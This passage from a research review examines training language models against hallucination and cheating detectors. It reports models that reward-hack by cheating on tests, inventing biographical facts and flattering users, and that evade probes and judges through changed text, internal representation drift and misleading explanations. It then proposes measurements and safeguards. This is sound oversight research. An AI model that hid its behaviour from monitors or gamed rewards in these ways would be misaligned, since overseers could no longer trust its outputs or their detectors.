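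In the medical task, every prompt included a leading question, and half of these suggested a wrong diagnosis. The first probe, trained to recognise flattery, had an AUROC of only 0.65 on this task. At its original threshold it caught 18 per cent of flattering answers, and penalising them did not reduce flattery. An improved design with a lower threshold caught 75 per cent, but it also flagged 48 per cent of acceptable answers. It cut flattery by 22.4 percentage points, to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole, while honest performance fell by only 1.2 points. An improved judge cut flattery by a similar amount, 23.2 points. A weak probe can therefore be useful, at least where false alarms do little harm.

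### Cheating first, drift later

In the programming runs with a probe penalty, semantic evasion always came first. Representation evasion began only once cheating had become the model's main behaviour, and representation drift averaged −0.24 by the end of the runs. A developer who tested only the finished model would see both kinds of evasion and could not tell which had first allowed it to cheat.

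The probe's score entered the reward as a number, with no gradient through the probe. According to Wong and colleagues, earlier studies had found such shifts when a probe supplied most of the reward or formed part of the loss. Their own study also found them when the probe's score was an ordinary penalty alongside a larger task reward.

Some of the drift could be a side effect of learning to program or to cheat. Matching runs in which the probe read a frozen model would have settled this, but Wong and colleagues report none. Still, the location of the drift suggests that the penalty caused much of it. The probe used for the penalty read layer 22 of 36, where drift was large. Drift was smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, while probes at layers 27 and 35 gave slightly higher scores than before.

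Fel and colleagues, by contrast, found that a probe lost no more accuracy when it read the live model than when it read a frozen one. The penalty nearly eliminated cheating in their runs, so training had few penalised answers left to act on. That may explain why their result differed, though the models and tasks were also different.

A more accurate probe did not reliably prevent drift. Wong and colleagues fitted a probe to answers from three of the unmonitored programming runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.983. When they repeated those three runs with this probe as a penalty, the model neither cheated nor drifted. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe again suppressed cheating, but drift averaged −0.32, at least as large as with the weaker probe.

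In one other run, drift developed without any cheating. The probe had a low threshold and at first flagged about 60 per cent of answers, all false alarms. Over 400 steps, the false alarms and the penalties they brought fell almost to zero, while average drift reached −0.2. But when Wong and colleagues ran the probe on cheating programs from other runs, its recall had fallen from 89 to 48 per cent. The training record did not show this drop, because the model was not cheating and the probe had almost stopped raising false alarms.

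### Errors with a pattern

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its performance during training. Wong and colleagues showed this with simulated monitors, whose verdicts were produced by taking the correct verdict for each program and reversing it at random in 10, 30 or 50 per cent of cases. The simulated monitors that were right 90 or 70 per cent of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. On test data, the real probe had been right 76 per cent of the time and the judge 86 per cent.

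Training a model against a detector that catches invented prizes but misses invented dates teaches it to invent dates, whereas random errors give it no such pattern to exploit. If a simulated monitor is right 90 per cent of the time, the average reward for cheating is 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

If a monitor is only 70 per cent accurate, the same arithmetic favours cheating. Cheating would earn 1.4 on average, while an honest attempt would earn about 0.65 because three in ten would trigger false alarms. Such a monitor should offer little protection even though its errors are random. Real monitors did no better, but this is as much evidence that they were weak as it is that random errors are an advantage.

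Tests on a fixed set of programs also didn't show how well judges would hold up during training. Four language models performed similarly as judges on the fixed set, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the trained model solved 19.4 per cent of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7 per cent with Qwen3 235B. Text that misled one judge also tended to mislead others. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy on the model's answers fell by 43 per cent, and the accuracy of three judges not used in the training fell by 30 to 34 per cent.

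### How hard the penalty pushes

Wong and colleagues varied the monitor's share of the reward by changing the weight of the penalty, the threshold and the way the score entered the reward. Runs with a larger share tended to show less cheating and more drift, but the correlation was much stronger for cheating (−0.65) than for drift (−0.24). Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relation accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in cheating and 6 per cent of the variation in drift. The share of reward is therefore a fairly good predictor of whether cheating takes hold, but a poor predictor of how far a particular run will drift.

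Screening drops flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. When probes did the flagging, screening produced no drift, but the model still learned cheats that the probe missed. In *Drop the Act* (2026), a similar use of a probe reduced reasoning written for show, and the fixed probe still identified such reasoning perfectly afterwards.

### Invented biographies

Of the three tasks, the third is closest to how developers of hallucination detectors intend them to be used. Qwen3-4B wrote one-paragraph biographies of famous people, with 1,496 people in the training set and 373 in the test set. One language model listed the checkable claims in each biography, and another compared them with the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. The reward combined scores for detail, correctness and quality, each between 0 and 1. The detail score was the number of claims divided by 15, capped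 at 1. The correctness score was the share of claims that the article supported, and a third language model rated quality. A small penalty discouraged very simple sentences.

Wong and colleagues created the loophole by giving detail twice the weight of correctness in the reward. Suppose the model knows only two facts about a person. If it writes just those two, the reward is 2 × 2/15 + 1, or 1.27. If it adds 13 false claims, the reward rises to 2 × 1 + 2/15, or 2.13. With equal weights, both biographies would score 1.13, so in this example the model gains from inventing claims only because detail has extra weight.

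The results on the test set, averaged over ten runs for each trained model, were:

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail counted twice, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| First probe design | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe design | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| First judge design | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
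| Improved judge design | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Without a monitor, the model learned to make about 14 claims per biography, of which Wikipedia supported roughly one in nine. Many of the others were plausible but false dates, names and places. The one-in-nine figure somewhat understates the model's accuracy, because a true claim counted as unsupported if the opening of the article didn't mention it. In a check of 25 biographies, people agreed with 88.5 per cent of the automatic verdicts.

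Wong and colleagues counted a biography as hallucinated if its correctness was below 0.2 and its detail above 0.7. The first probe and the first judge did not reduce the share of such biographies. Compared with training without a monitor, the improved probe design cut it by 9 percentage points and the improved judge design cut it by 86.2 points, to almost zero. But the improved judge did not undo all the damage from the faulty reward. Wikipedia supported 32 per cent of claims in those runs, compared with 49 per cent when detail had its ordinary weight.

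The overall score would have misled a developer here, because the unmonitored model invented most of its claims but scored higher than the model trained with the improved judge. With equal weights and the penalty for simple sentences included, the totals were 1.46 for the unmonitored model and 1.25 for the other.

The probe was weak from the start. It had been trained on a general hallucination dataset, and its AUROC on biographies was 0.68. At the threshold used in the improved design, it caught 68 per cent of hallucinated biographies and flagged 32 per cent of the others. (The paper's main text gives the 68 per cent as recall on the training dataset, but its appendix gives it as recall on biographies held back for testing.) Recall was only about 30 per cent on the hallucinated biographies that emerged during training. If the false-positive rate was still 32 per cent by then, the probe did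 no better than flagging biographies at random.

Wong and colleagues give no drift figures for the biographies, so the fall in recall could reflect new kinds of false claim, altered hidden states or both. New kinds of false claim are the more likely cause, because the improved design screened out flagged biographies and screening produced no drift in the programming runs. However, this is an inference from a different task.

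The gap between 9 and 86 points does not show that reading text is better than reading a model's internals. Before training, Qwen3 235B had an AUROC of 0.66 as a judge of biographies, about the same as the probe, and it failed just as completely. Success required both a lower threshold and a more capable judge. Every judge in the study had at least 235 billion parameters, while the probe read the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model, and a much larger model may know more about famous people. Wong and colleagues also had a better probe, fitted to biographies from unmonitored runs, which reached an AUROC of 0.92 on 93 test examples, but they did not use it in training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a hallucination probe fitted to other data, but weaker evidence about one fitted to the task.

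### From lie detectors to attention spectra

Cundy and Gleave's detector read only the original model, so their experiment could reveal semantic evasion but not whether training rewards representation evasion. The same limit would apply if a developer used an attention-spectrum detector to label prepared answers before training.

The difficulty would be accuracy. Cundy and Gleave's detector could catch about 91 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of truthful answers. If the scores of true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with LapEigvals' best AUROC of 0.889 would have to flag about 33 per cent of true answers to catch 90 per cent of false ones, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 would have to flag about 63 per cent. Sending every flagged answer to expert reviewers would cost nearly as much as having them check everything.

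A developer could avoid the cost of review by giving every flagged answer a negative reward. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception rose again when the detector caught more than 90 per cent of lies. They attribute this to the growing number of false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such harm, even with a detector that flagged about half of the truthful answers, but they did not measure how the training affected the model's other abilities.

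Wong and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a model hiding from a detector, because their probe read the live model. It shows that an ordinary penalty can change the internal quantities a probe depends on. It is uncertain whether attention spectra would change as readily. Wong and colleagues' probe read hidden states at one layer, and the drift was concentrated near that layer. LapEigvals reads every layer, so a shift in only a few might leave much of its score unchanged. But a probe that gives most of its weight to a few dozen inputs, like the sparse version of SinkProbe, could be almost as vulnerable as one that reads a single layer.

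The run that drifted without cheating suggests a further problem for attention-spectrum detectors. They raise so many false alarms that a model could increase its reward by changing its attention while still telling the truth. The detector would then be less able to recognise false answers if they appeared later.

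## How can a developer tell a more truthful model from a hidden signal?

A detector's average score can fall during training because the model has become more truthful, has learned semantic or representation evasion, or gives answers of a different length. Ordinary training can also shift the model's attention enough to lower the score. A developer can tell these causes apart by running the frozen base model and the trained model on the same answers, checking the answers against outside sources, and repeating the training without the detector.

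### Splitting a drop in the score

Here is an invented example. Before training, a model answers 1,000 questions, and the detector gives the answers an average score of 0.70. After training, the model answers the same questions again, and the average is 0.30. The developer then has the frozen base model read the new answers and runs the detector on its attention. This gives an average of 0.55. The drop of 0.40 therefore has two parts:

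0.70 − 0.30 = (0.70 − 0.55) + (0.55 − 0.30) = 0.15 + 0.25.

The 0.15 comes from changed text, because the same model processed both sets of answers. For the 0.25, two models processed identical text, so it comes from changed internals and corresponds to an average representation drift of −0.25. None of the 0.25 reflects better answers, since a made-up date is equally false whichever model processes it.

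Fact-checking the answers shows how much of the 0.15 drop is real improvement. Suppose 75 per cent of the original answers were false, and the detector, run on the base model, scored false answers 0.80 on average and true ones 0.40. If these two averages had stayed the same, the overall average could have fallen only because a smaller share of the answers were false. Any drop beyond what that smaller share explains must come from other changes in the text.

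| False answers after training | Drop from fewer false answers | Drop from other changes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 60% | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 37.5% | 0.15 | 0 |

If the checkers find that 60 per cent of the new answers are false, the model has improved, but that improvement accounts for only 0.06 of the total drop of 0.40. The other 0.09 that comes from the changed text might be due to shorter answers or to false claims of a kind the detector misses.

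Checking claims is expensive: in *Features as Rewards*, grading a response with a language model that searched the web cost about 90 times as much as grading it with a probe. But a random sample of 400 answers is enough to estimate the share that are false, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The checkers should not know the detector's scores. They should count true claims as well as false ones, because a model can avoid errors by saying less.

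A further reading, in which the trained model reads the old answers, shows whether the detector can still tell true from false. Suppose it gives an average of 0.50, down from 0.70. This average could hide two very different changes:

| | False answers | True answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model reads the old answers | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, if all scores fall equally | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
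| Trained model, if only false answers' scores fall | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If all scores fall by the same amount, the detector ranks the answers as well as before, and the developer only needs to lower the detector's threshold. If only the scores of false answers fall, the gap between the scores of false and true answers shrinks from 0.40 to 0.13, and changing the threshold can't restore the detector's earlier ability to separate them. The developer should therefore report score drift separately for true and false answers.

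### Ordinary training also changes attention

The split doesn't show why the internals changed. To find out, the developer needs a control run with the same data, rewards and number of steps but no detector. If training against the detector produces a drift of −0.20 on the old answers and the control run produces −0.15, training against the detector accounts for only about −0.05.

Several studies have found that ordinary training changes attention. In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël (2026) compared the Fiedler values of six pretrained models with those of eight models tuned to follow instructions. The average was 0.472 for the pretrained models and 0.383 for the tuned ones, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from 0.003 to 0.177. The two groups contained different models, so Noël describes the lower value as associated with this tuning, not caused by it. If tuning does lower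 Fiedler values, a detector that treats low values as a warning sign could raise more alarms after ordinary training. The drop could also offset a rise caused by evasion, and so hide the evasion.

Attention sinks often survive instruction tuning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured the share of heads in which the first token's sink score was above 0.3. In Llama-3-8B, the share was 99.0 per cent before tuning and 98.9 per cent after. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 97.5 to 88.3 per cent. This measure can miss large changes in the spectrum, because a head whose sink score fell from 0.95 to 0.40 would still be above the threshold.

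Other changes in attention depend on what the training rewards. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on visual reasoning increased attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens in the middle and later layers but left the early layers largely unchanged. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), fine-tuning a model to respect users' stated preferences raised its attention to those preferences by up to 4.97 per cent. *OI-Bench* (2026) found that models divided their attention among multiple-choice options differently after two common kinds of preference training. These changes all occurred without training against a detector, so a change in attention is weak evidence of hiding unless it exceeds the change in a control run.

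### Ordinary training can weaken a probe

In some tests, truthfulness probes have still worked well after a model was fine-tuned. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, fitted probes to the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and used them to classify short true and false statements in two fine-tuned versions. Across six datasets, the accuracy of these probes ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of probes fitted to the fine-tuned versions themselves. But the researchers supplied the statements, which covered simple facts such as which country a city is in, whereas a hallucination detector has to judge answers that the model writes.

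A large internal change doesn't necessarily harm a probe, so a developer who measures only the size of the change may overestimate the damage. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) studied probes that detect harmful requests in four model families. Further training rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 17 to 35 degrees, but the original probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

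*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found larger losses. Duan froze probes for four safety-related properties and then fine-tuned the models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The median AUROC fell by 0.037, and 43 per cent of the tests showed a loss of at least 0.05. The losses depended on the property. Across all the updates Duan tried, 57 per cent of tests of probes for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8 per cent for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. Storing the weights less precisely, without any training, did almost no harm. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between fine-tuning and reduced precision.

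Probes that read a model's answers may be more fragile than probes that read its prompts. In a small check by Duan, AUROC fell by 0.082 for answers and 0.030 for prompts. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship transferred well while the model was reading the text but less well when it formed its answer. Attention-spectrum detectors usually cover the prompt and the answer together, so either result could apply to them.

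The evidence is mixed on how much reinforcement learning changes a model's hidden states. In a preliminary check, Tsatsos found that it had barely changed those of the available models. But in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. They used a probe to identify which of several tasks the prompt had assigned to a given name. The probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, although the reward did not depend on the probe. Without a control run, a developer could easily mistake a loss of this size for evasion.

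These probes all use hidden states. The closest evidence for attention spectra comes from *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026), which compared spectral measures across models, including pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. The broad trends were the same across models, but the sizes of the measures differed. A probe with fixed coefficients and a fixed threshold depends on those sizes, so it might fail even where the trends hold.

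### Fitting a fresh detector

If the original detector has become less accurate, the developer can fit new ones to the trained model, using stored answers that fact-checkers have already labelled. There are three main possibilities:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A new spectral probe works | The signal has moved within the spectrum |
| Only another kind of probe works | The signal has left the spectrum but remains elsewhere in the model |
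| No probe works | The signal has gone, or the probes cannot reach it |

In published tests on hidden states, the signal has usually moved rather than disappeared. Duan found that retrained probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models directly against a harmfulness probe by including its score in the training loss. When the probe stayed fixed, its part of the loss fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers, but new probes could still recognise harmfulness. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, a refitted probe recovered only about half of the lost performance, reaching 0.792. They warn that this doesn't show how much of the information had moved and how much had disappeared.

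For LapEigvals, the developer should refit the whole method, not just the final regression. If the signal has moved to eigenvalues that the original version drops, or to combinations that its compression step discards, refitting only the regression will not recover it. The developer should then try attention measures that are not based on the spectrum, such as LookbackLens, which Binkowski and colleagues discuss. It compares the attention each new token gives to the prompt with the attention it gives to the answer so far. A probe on hidden states would show whether the signal has left the attention matrices altogether.

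Attention depends on the words of a text, so a fresh probe might also succeed merely by detecting a style that is common in false answers. Tsatsos checked for a similar problem by comparing probes with a classifier that used only the words of each request. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the classifier's on a test set with alarming words in both harmful and harmless requests, but only 0.03 to 0.20 higher on a second set. If a text-only classifier does as well as the fresh spectral probe, the probe's success is weak evidence about the model's internals.

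A probe's failure to find a signal is also hard to interpret. The probe may have had too few examples, or the model may never have represented the difference between a true date and an invented one. The developer should fit the same kinds of probe to the frozen base model and the control run, using the same answers. If no probe finds a signal in any of the three models, these probes probably could never have detected it.

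### Controlling for length and the share of false answers

Length alone can change an attention spectrum, so the stored answers should include true and false ones of similar length. Otherwise, the original detector may seem to fail just because the trained model writes shorter answers.

The share of false answers affects some measures of a detector's accuracy, even when the detector has not changed. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of false answers and flags 20 per cent of true ones. If half the answers are false, 80 per cent of its alarms are correct, but if a tenth are false, only 31 per cent are. A model that becomes more truthful can therefore make its detector look worse. It also produces fewer false answers for fitting a new probe. If only 5 per cent are false, 1,000 answers contain 50 false examples, which may be too few.

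A stored test set with equal numbers of true and false answers avoids both problems. It should include answers from the original model, the control run and the run trained against the detector, because each may produce different kinds of error. Developers should keep the results for each source separate, since a combined average could look good even if the detector fails on new kinds of error.

### An experiment on the attention spectrum

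A direct experiment could use the biography task of Wong and colleagues, whose reward favours invented detail. The detector could be LapEigvals or SinkProbe, fitted to biographies from the original model and from runs without a detector. The experiment would need seven versions of the training, or arms:

| Arm | Reward or loss | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Detail counts twice, no detector | Measures drift and false claims in ordinary training |
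| Sound reward | Detail and correctness count equally, no detector | Shows how truthful the model becomes when inventing facts doesn't pay |
| Frozen reader | Penalty from the base model's attention | Rewards changes in text only |
| Live reader | Penalty from the trained model's attention | Tests whether a penalty also moves the spectrum |
| Loss term | Gradient through the detector's score | Puts direct pressure on attention |
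| Random errors | Penalty from fact-checks, with errors added at random at the detector's error rates | Tests whether patterns in the detector's errors matter |
| Hidden-state probe | Penalty from a live probe of similar accuracy | Tests whether attention spectra are harder to move than hidden states |

All arms except the one with a sound reward should count detail twice, and the penalties should make up a similar share of the reward. The loss-term arm looks practical because, in *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models with a similar term. To protect models from harmful fine-tuning data, they penalised heads whose attention sinks were stronger for harmful answers than for refusals. This reduced harmful answers while largely preserving accuracy on the fine-tuning task. They did not test whether a model could evade a detector.

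At regular intervals, the researchers would fact-check new biographies, count their claims and record their length. They would run the base model and the trained model on both the new biographies and a stored, balanced set. They would also use the stored set to test the original detector and fit new ones. Because a LapEigvals eigenvalue combines sink scores and self-attention, the researchers should record the two separately, along with the lengths of the value vectors. They should also check whether the model's output probabilities on the stored texts have changed. If the spectrum changed a lot and the output probabilities hardly changed, that would be the clearest sign that the model can change its spectrum without changing its outputs.

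If the detector's score fell, these results would distinguish the main explanations:

| Explanation | False claims, compared with the control | Base model's score on new biographies | Original detector on stored biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more truthful | Fewer | Falls about as far as the fact-checks predict | As accurate as in the control |
| Semantic evasion | About as many | Falls | As accurate as in the control |
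| Representation evasion | About as many | Stays high | Less accurate than in the control |

Mixed results are likely. If false claims became rarer but the detector became less accurate than in the control run, the model would be both more truthful and harder to monitor.

Using ten runs per arm, as Wong and colleagues did, would take 70 runs, enough to find a large effect but not a small or rare one. For their original programming probe, the 95 per cent interval for average drift ran from −0.37 to −0.12, so an effect of a few hundredths could easily go unnoticed. If one run in four led to evasion, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in ten.

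If the detector misses many invented facts from the start, training puts little pressure on the model to change its attention. Finding no drift would then be weak evidence that training can't easily move the spectrum. The researchers should therefore run the live-reader arm with both a weak and a strong spectral detector, and check each time that the model still produces false answers that the detector penalises.

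## Which safeguards reduce the risk?

The safest way to use an attention-spectrum detector is to run it only after training is finished. A developer who trains with one can lower the risk of representation evasion by running the detector on a frozen base model, or by dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them. Neither step stops the model from learning to make false claims that the detector misses, so the developer still has to check facts. Nobody appears to have tested any of these safeguards on attention spectra. The evidence for them comes from probes on hidden states, language models that judge text, and defences for graph neural networks.

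### Keeping the detector out of training

If the detector's score has no effect on training, training does not reward answers or attention patterns for lowering it. Suppose half of a developer's candidate models are truthful, and 90 per cent of the truthful models pass a test with the detector, compared with 30 per cent of the others. A model that passes then has a 75 per cent chance of being truthful. If training against the detector raises the pass rate of untruthful models to 90 per cent as well, a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being truthful, the same as before the test.

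Passing the test is much weaker evidence of truthfulness when truthful models are rare. If only one candidate in a hundred is truthful, a model that passes has about a 3 per cent chance of being truthful, even without training against the detector. Repeated testing also makes the detector less reliable, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until some model passes is selecting for low scores, though more slowly than reinforcement learning would. Ordinary training can weaken the detector too, so the developer should recheck it against fact-checked answers from each new model.

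A developer who keeps the detector out of training loses that signal and has to reduce hallucinations in other ways. The most direct way is to stop rewarding invented facts. In Wong and colleagues' biography task, the model learned to invent facts because the added detail raised its total reward even as its correctness fell.

Easier training problems also reduced cheating in the programming task, which used three sets of problems that the model solved 20, 38 and 49 per cent of the time before training. Without a monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in cheating, compared with 60 per cent of runs on the easiest. When cheating appeared on the easiest set, it started about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of those runs changed little, so the easier problems did not merely delay the cheating. In the biography task, however, easier examples made the probe slightly less effective.

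### Reading the reward from a frozen model

With a frozen reader, the reward depends only on the text, so the model being trained gains nothing by changing its own attention. However, every answer must also be run through a second model. An attention-spectrum detector makes this extra pass more demanding because it needs the attention weights of every head, which fast software usually discards.

The frozen reader can be a different model from the one being trained. Wolf and colleagues kept their probe on a Qwen model and used it to train models from two other families to write problems of suitable difficulty. For Mistral-7B, the share of suitable programming problems rose from 5.2 to 9.6 per cent, while a Phi model improved less. A developer could therefore try using one well-tested reader for several models. This may work less well for hallucinations, because uncertainty in one model's attention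 may not reflect what another model has learned about a subject such as Mandela.

A frozen reader does not prevent semantic evasion, and it can push a model towards a narrow range of answers. Wolf and colleagues' model, for example, came to write mostly programming problems about sorting. A spectral detector might similarly favour one length or style of answer. A frozen reader also does not guarantee that the detector will still work on the trained model. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, a frozen reader preserved the original probe no better than a live one did.

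### Restraining the outputs and the attention

KL regularisation did not prevent representation drift in Wong and colleagues' programming runs, all of which used it. They report no matching runs without it, so it may still have reduced the drift.

Wolf and colleagues found that stronger regularisation kept their model's problems more varied but left fewer of them at the right difficulty. At the weak setting of 0.02, a run on mathematics collapsed completely. They settled on 0.1 for mathematics and 0.05 for programming, which suggests that developers have to tune the strength for each task.

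Because KL regularisation ignores changes in attention that leave the output probabilities alone, a developer might penalise changes in attention directly. One possible term is

μ·Σ(A − A₀)²,

where A is the trained model's attention, A₀ is the frozen base model's attention to the same text, and the sum covers every weight in every head. This would reduce evasion without eliminating it. Suppose the detector's part of the loss falls by λg for each unit of attention that moves. Moving x units then saves λgx and costs μx², so the loss is lowest at x = λg/(2μ). Doubling μ halves the movement but never brings it to zero.

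The term also takes a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8B has about 20 million attention weights to compare in a text of 200 tokens, and about 8 billion in a text of 4,000. Comparing only the sink scores would take less, but training could then change the rest of the attention without penalty. Either version might block useful learning, since a model has to change its attention to rely more on a source document. The closest evidence comes from *MHSA*, whose corrector preserved more correct detail in image captions when its loss limited the changes to attention. That experiment did not test whether the limit kept a detector accurate.

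### Screening out flagged answers

Screening flagged answers out of the training data reduces the pressure on a model to lower its detector scores, because the removed answers bring no penalty and the rest earn the same reward whatever their scores. In Wong and colleagues' programming runs, screening with a probe eliminated representation drift, but the model still learned cheats that the probe missed. Screening with a language model as judge didn't help. In the biography task, a penalty would have reduced hallucination slightly more than screening did.

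Screening training answers with a weak detector wastes a lot of data. By the earlier estimate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75, set to flag 90 per cent of the false answers, would also flag about 63 per cent of the true ones.

| | False answers | True answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| After screening | 13 | 47 | 60 |

Filtering lowers the share of false answers from 50 to about 21 per cent, but it removes three-quarters of the data. With 16 answers to each prompt, about four would remain on average, which leaves few to compare. The remaining false answers keep their full reward. If they share a trait, such as being short, training can make answers with that trait common.

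### Refitting the detector on fresh outputs

A developer can also collect new answers during training, fact-check them and refit the detector. Wolf and colleagues tried a version of this on programming problems. They collected problems that their probe had scored highly but that had the wrong difficulty, and trained a second probe to recognise them. Adding the second probe to the reward preserved most of the improvement without the collapse into one topic. The test was small, and they call the result preliminary.

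The main burden is labelling. If 5 per cent of the model's answers are false, the developer has to check about 4,000 answers to find 200 false ones. As the model improves, each refit requires checking more answers.

Refitting is less risky with a frozen reader, because the new detector only has to cover new kinds of false claim. With a live reader, each refit penalises false answers that the previous detector had stopped recognising. Training could then favour changes that refitting cannot correct for, until simple probes stop working altogether. No experiment described here ran long enough to show whether this happens. A developer who refits a live detector should at least keep another detector that never affects training.

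### Weighting attention by the value vectors

Many changes in attention have little effect on a model's answers because they involve tokens with short value vectors. A detector could ignore most of these changes by multiplying each attention weight Aᵤᵢ by ‖Vᵢ‖, the length of the value vector. For LapEigvals, this multiplies a whole column of the matrix by the same number, so the eigenvalue sᵢ − Aᵢᵢ becomes

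‖Vᵢ‖(sᵢ − Aᵢᵢ).

In the four-token example, suppose the value vectors have length 0.1 for the first token, which is a sink, 0.3 for the third, which is a comma, and 1 for the other two. Moving 0.1 of the last token's attention from the sink to the comma changes the head's output by at most 0.04.

| Eigenvalue of | Ordinary, before and after | Weighted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The sink | −0.325, −0.350 | −0.0325, −0.0350 |
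| The comma | 0, 0.050 | 0, 0.015 |

The weighting also counters what happened in Pruthi and colleagues' simplest model, where longer vectors made up for low attention to some words. If every token's attention to a word halves while the word's value vector doubles in length, the ordinary eigenvalue halves and the weighted one stays the same.

Even with weighting, some changes to the model can move the eigenvalues without affecting its output. For example, attention can shift from one token to two others whose value vectors average to the first token's. Training could also halve every value vector and double the output projection W, which would leave the output unchanged but halve every weighted eigenvalue. Weighting by the length of VᵢW instead of Vᵢ would keep this rescaling from changing the eigenvalues. In models with gates, the detector would also have to include the gate.

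It is also unknown how well a weighted version of LapEigvals would detect hallucinations. SinkProbe relies more on sinks with long value vectors, which suggests that weighting would keep much of the signal. A developer could check this with little compute on a finished model before trying it in training.

### Why several detectors can fail together

Adding a detector helps only if it catches false answers that the others miss. Suppose two detectors each miss a share m of false answers, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

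m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two detectors each miss 20 per cent of hallucinated answers, both miss 4 per cent when their misses are independent, 12 per cent when the correlation is 0.5, and 20 per cent when they always miss the same answers. A second detector also adds false alarms. If each independently flags 10 per cent of true answers, together they flag 19 per cent.

Different spectral detectors may have highly correlated errors, because they all depend on the same attention weights. Moving 0.1 of the last token's attention from the first token to the third, as above, changes the inputs of all three main designs:

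| Detector | Input before | Input after |
|---|---|---|
| SinkProbe | 0.675, 0.333, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.333, 0.15, 0.1 |
| LapEigvals | −0.325, 0.133, 0, 0 | −0.35, 0.133, 0.05, 0 |
| Noël's Fiedler value | 0.521 | 0.574 |

Using all three would be a poor substitute for one detector with a different source of information.

Wolf and colleagues got a modest benefit from rewarding the lower of two probes' scores. The table gives results for problems aimed at two models of different sizes.

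| Reward | Suitable problems, smaller model | Most common topic | Suitable problems, larger model | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 10.1% | 32% | 5.3% | 29% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 74% | 12.6% | 67% |
| Lower of two scores | 17.3% | 69% | 9.8% | 54% |

For the larger model, the second probe made the problems more varied but somewhat less suitable. For the smaller model, the change in variety was within the margin of error.

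Detectors from different companies can share a weakness. Wong and colleagues used one judge in training, and found that three judges not used in training lost accuracy too. Their estimates of the losses are rough, since they come from three runs and the 95 per cent intervals stretch from about 12 to 51 per cent. All the judges used the same prompt, and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have avoided the problem.

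The text of the cheating programs may explain why. In runs against a judge, the share of cheating programs followed by an explanation rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. The judge was slightly more likely to miss a cheat when such features were present, although each correlation was very weak. A reassuring explanation would plausibly mislead many language models in the same way. Asking a judge to reason before deciding did not reliably help, as it made one judge more accurate at the end of training and another less accurate.

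For hallucinations, the best check to pair with a spectral detector is probably a fact-checker that uses outside sources, because its errors depend on those sources and not on the model's attention. A probe on hidden states needs less computation but is less independent. Adding hidden states to attention improved Frasca and colleagues' detector on two of three datasets, so the two seem to carry partly different information. But a transformer computes its attention from its hidden states, so a change in the hidden states can affect both detectors. The developer should measure how often both detectors miss the same hallucinations, using answers from the original model and from a model trained against one of the detectors.

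### How defences for graph models fared

Research on graph neural networks has a longer record of safeguards that looked strong and then failed. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) studied Nettack, an attack that makes a network misclassify one chosen node by changing a few edges around it. They found that the attack mainly disturbed the small singular values of the table of edges. Their defence, low-rank filtering, rebuilds the table from only its r largest singular values.

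Entezari and colleagues chose r by estimating the attack's size. Nettack makes d + 2 changes around a node with d neighbours, and the largest singular value of these changes is √(d + 2). This value is 3 for a node with seven neighbours, so a filter that discards singular values below 4 should remove most of the attack. On Citeseer, where fewer than 1 per cent of nodes have more than 20 neighbours, filtering cut Nettack's success rate from 98 to 36 per cent. Entezari and colleagues also built an attack on the large singular values, which fooled the filtered network. This attack visibly changed how many neighbours nodes had, and when they corrected for this, it moved back to the small singular values.

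In *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2020) tried to recover the original graph while training the network. Their method, Pro-GNN, starts from the attacked table of edges A and looks for a cleaner table S that minimises

‖A − S‖² + α‖S‖₁ + β‖S‖* + γ·Tr(XᵀLX),

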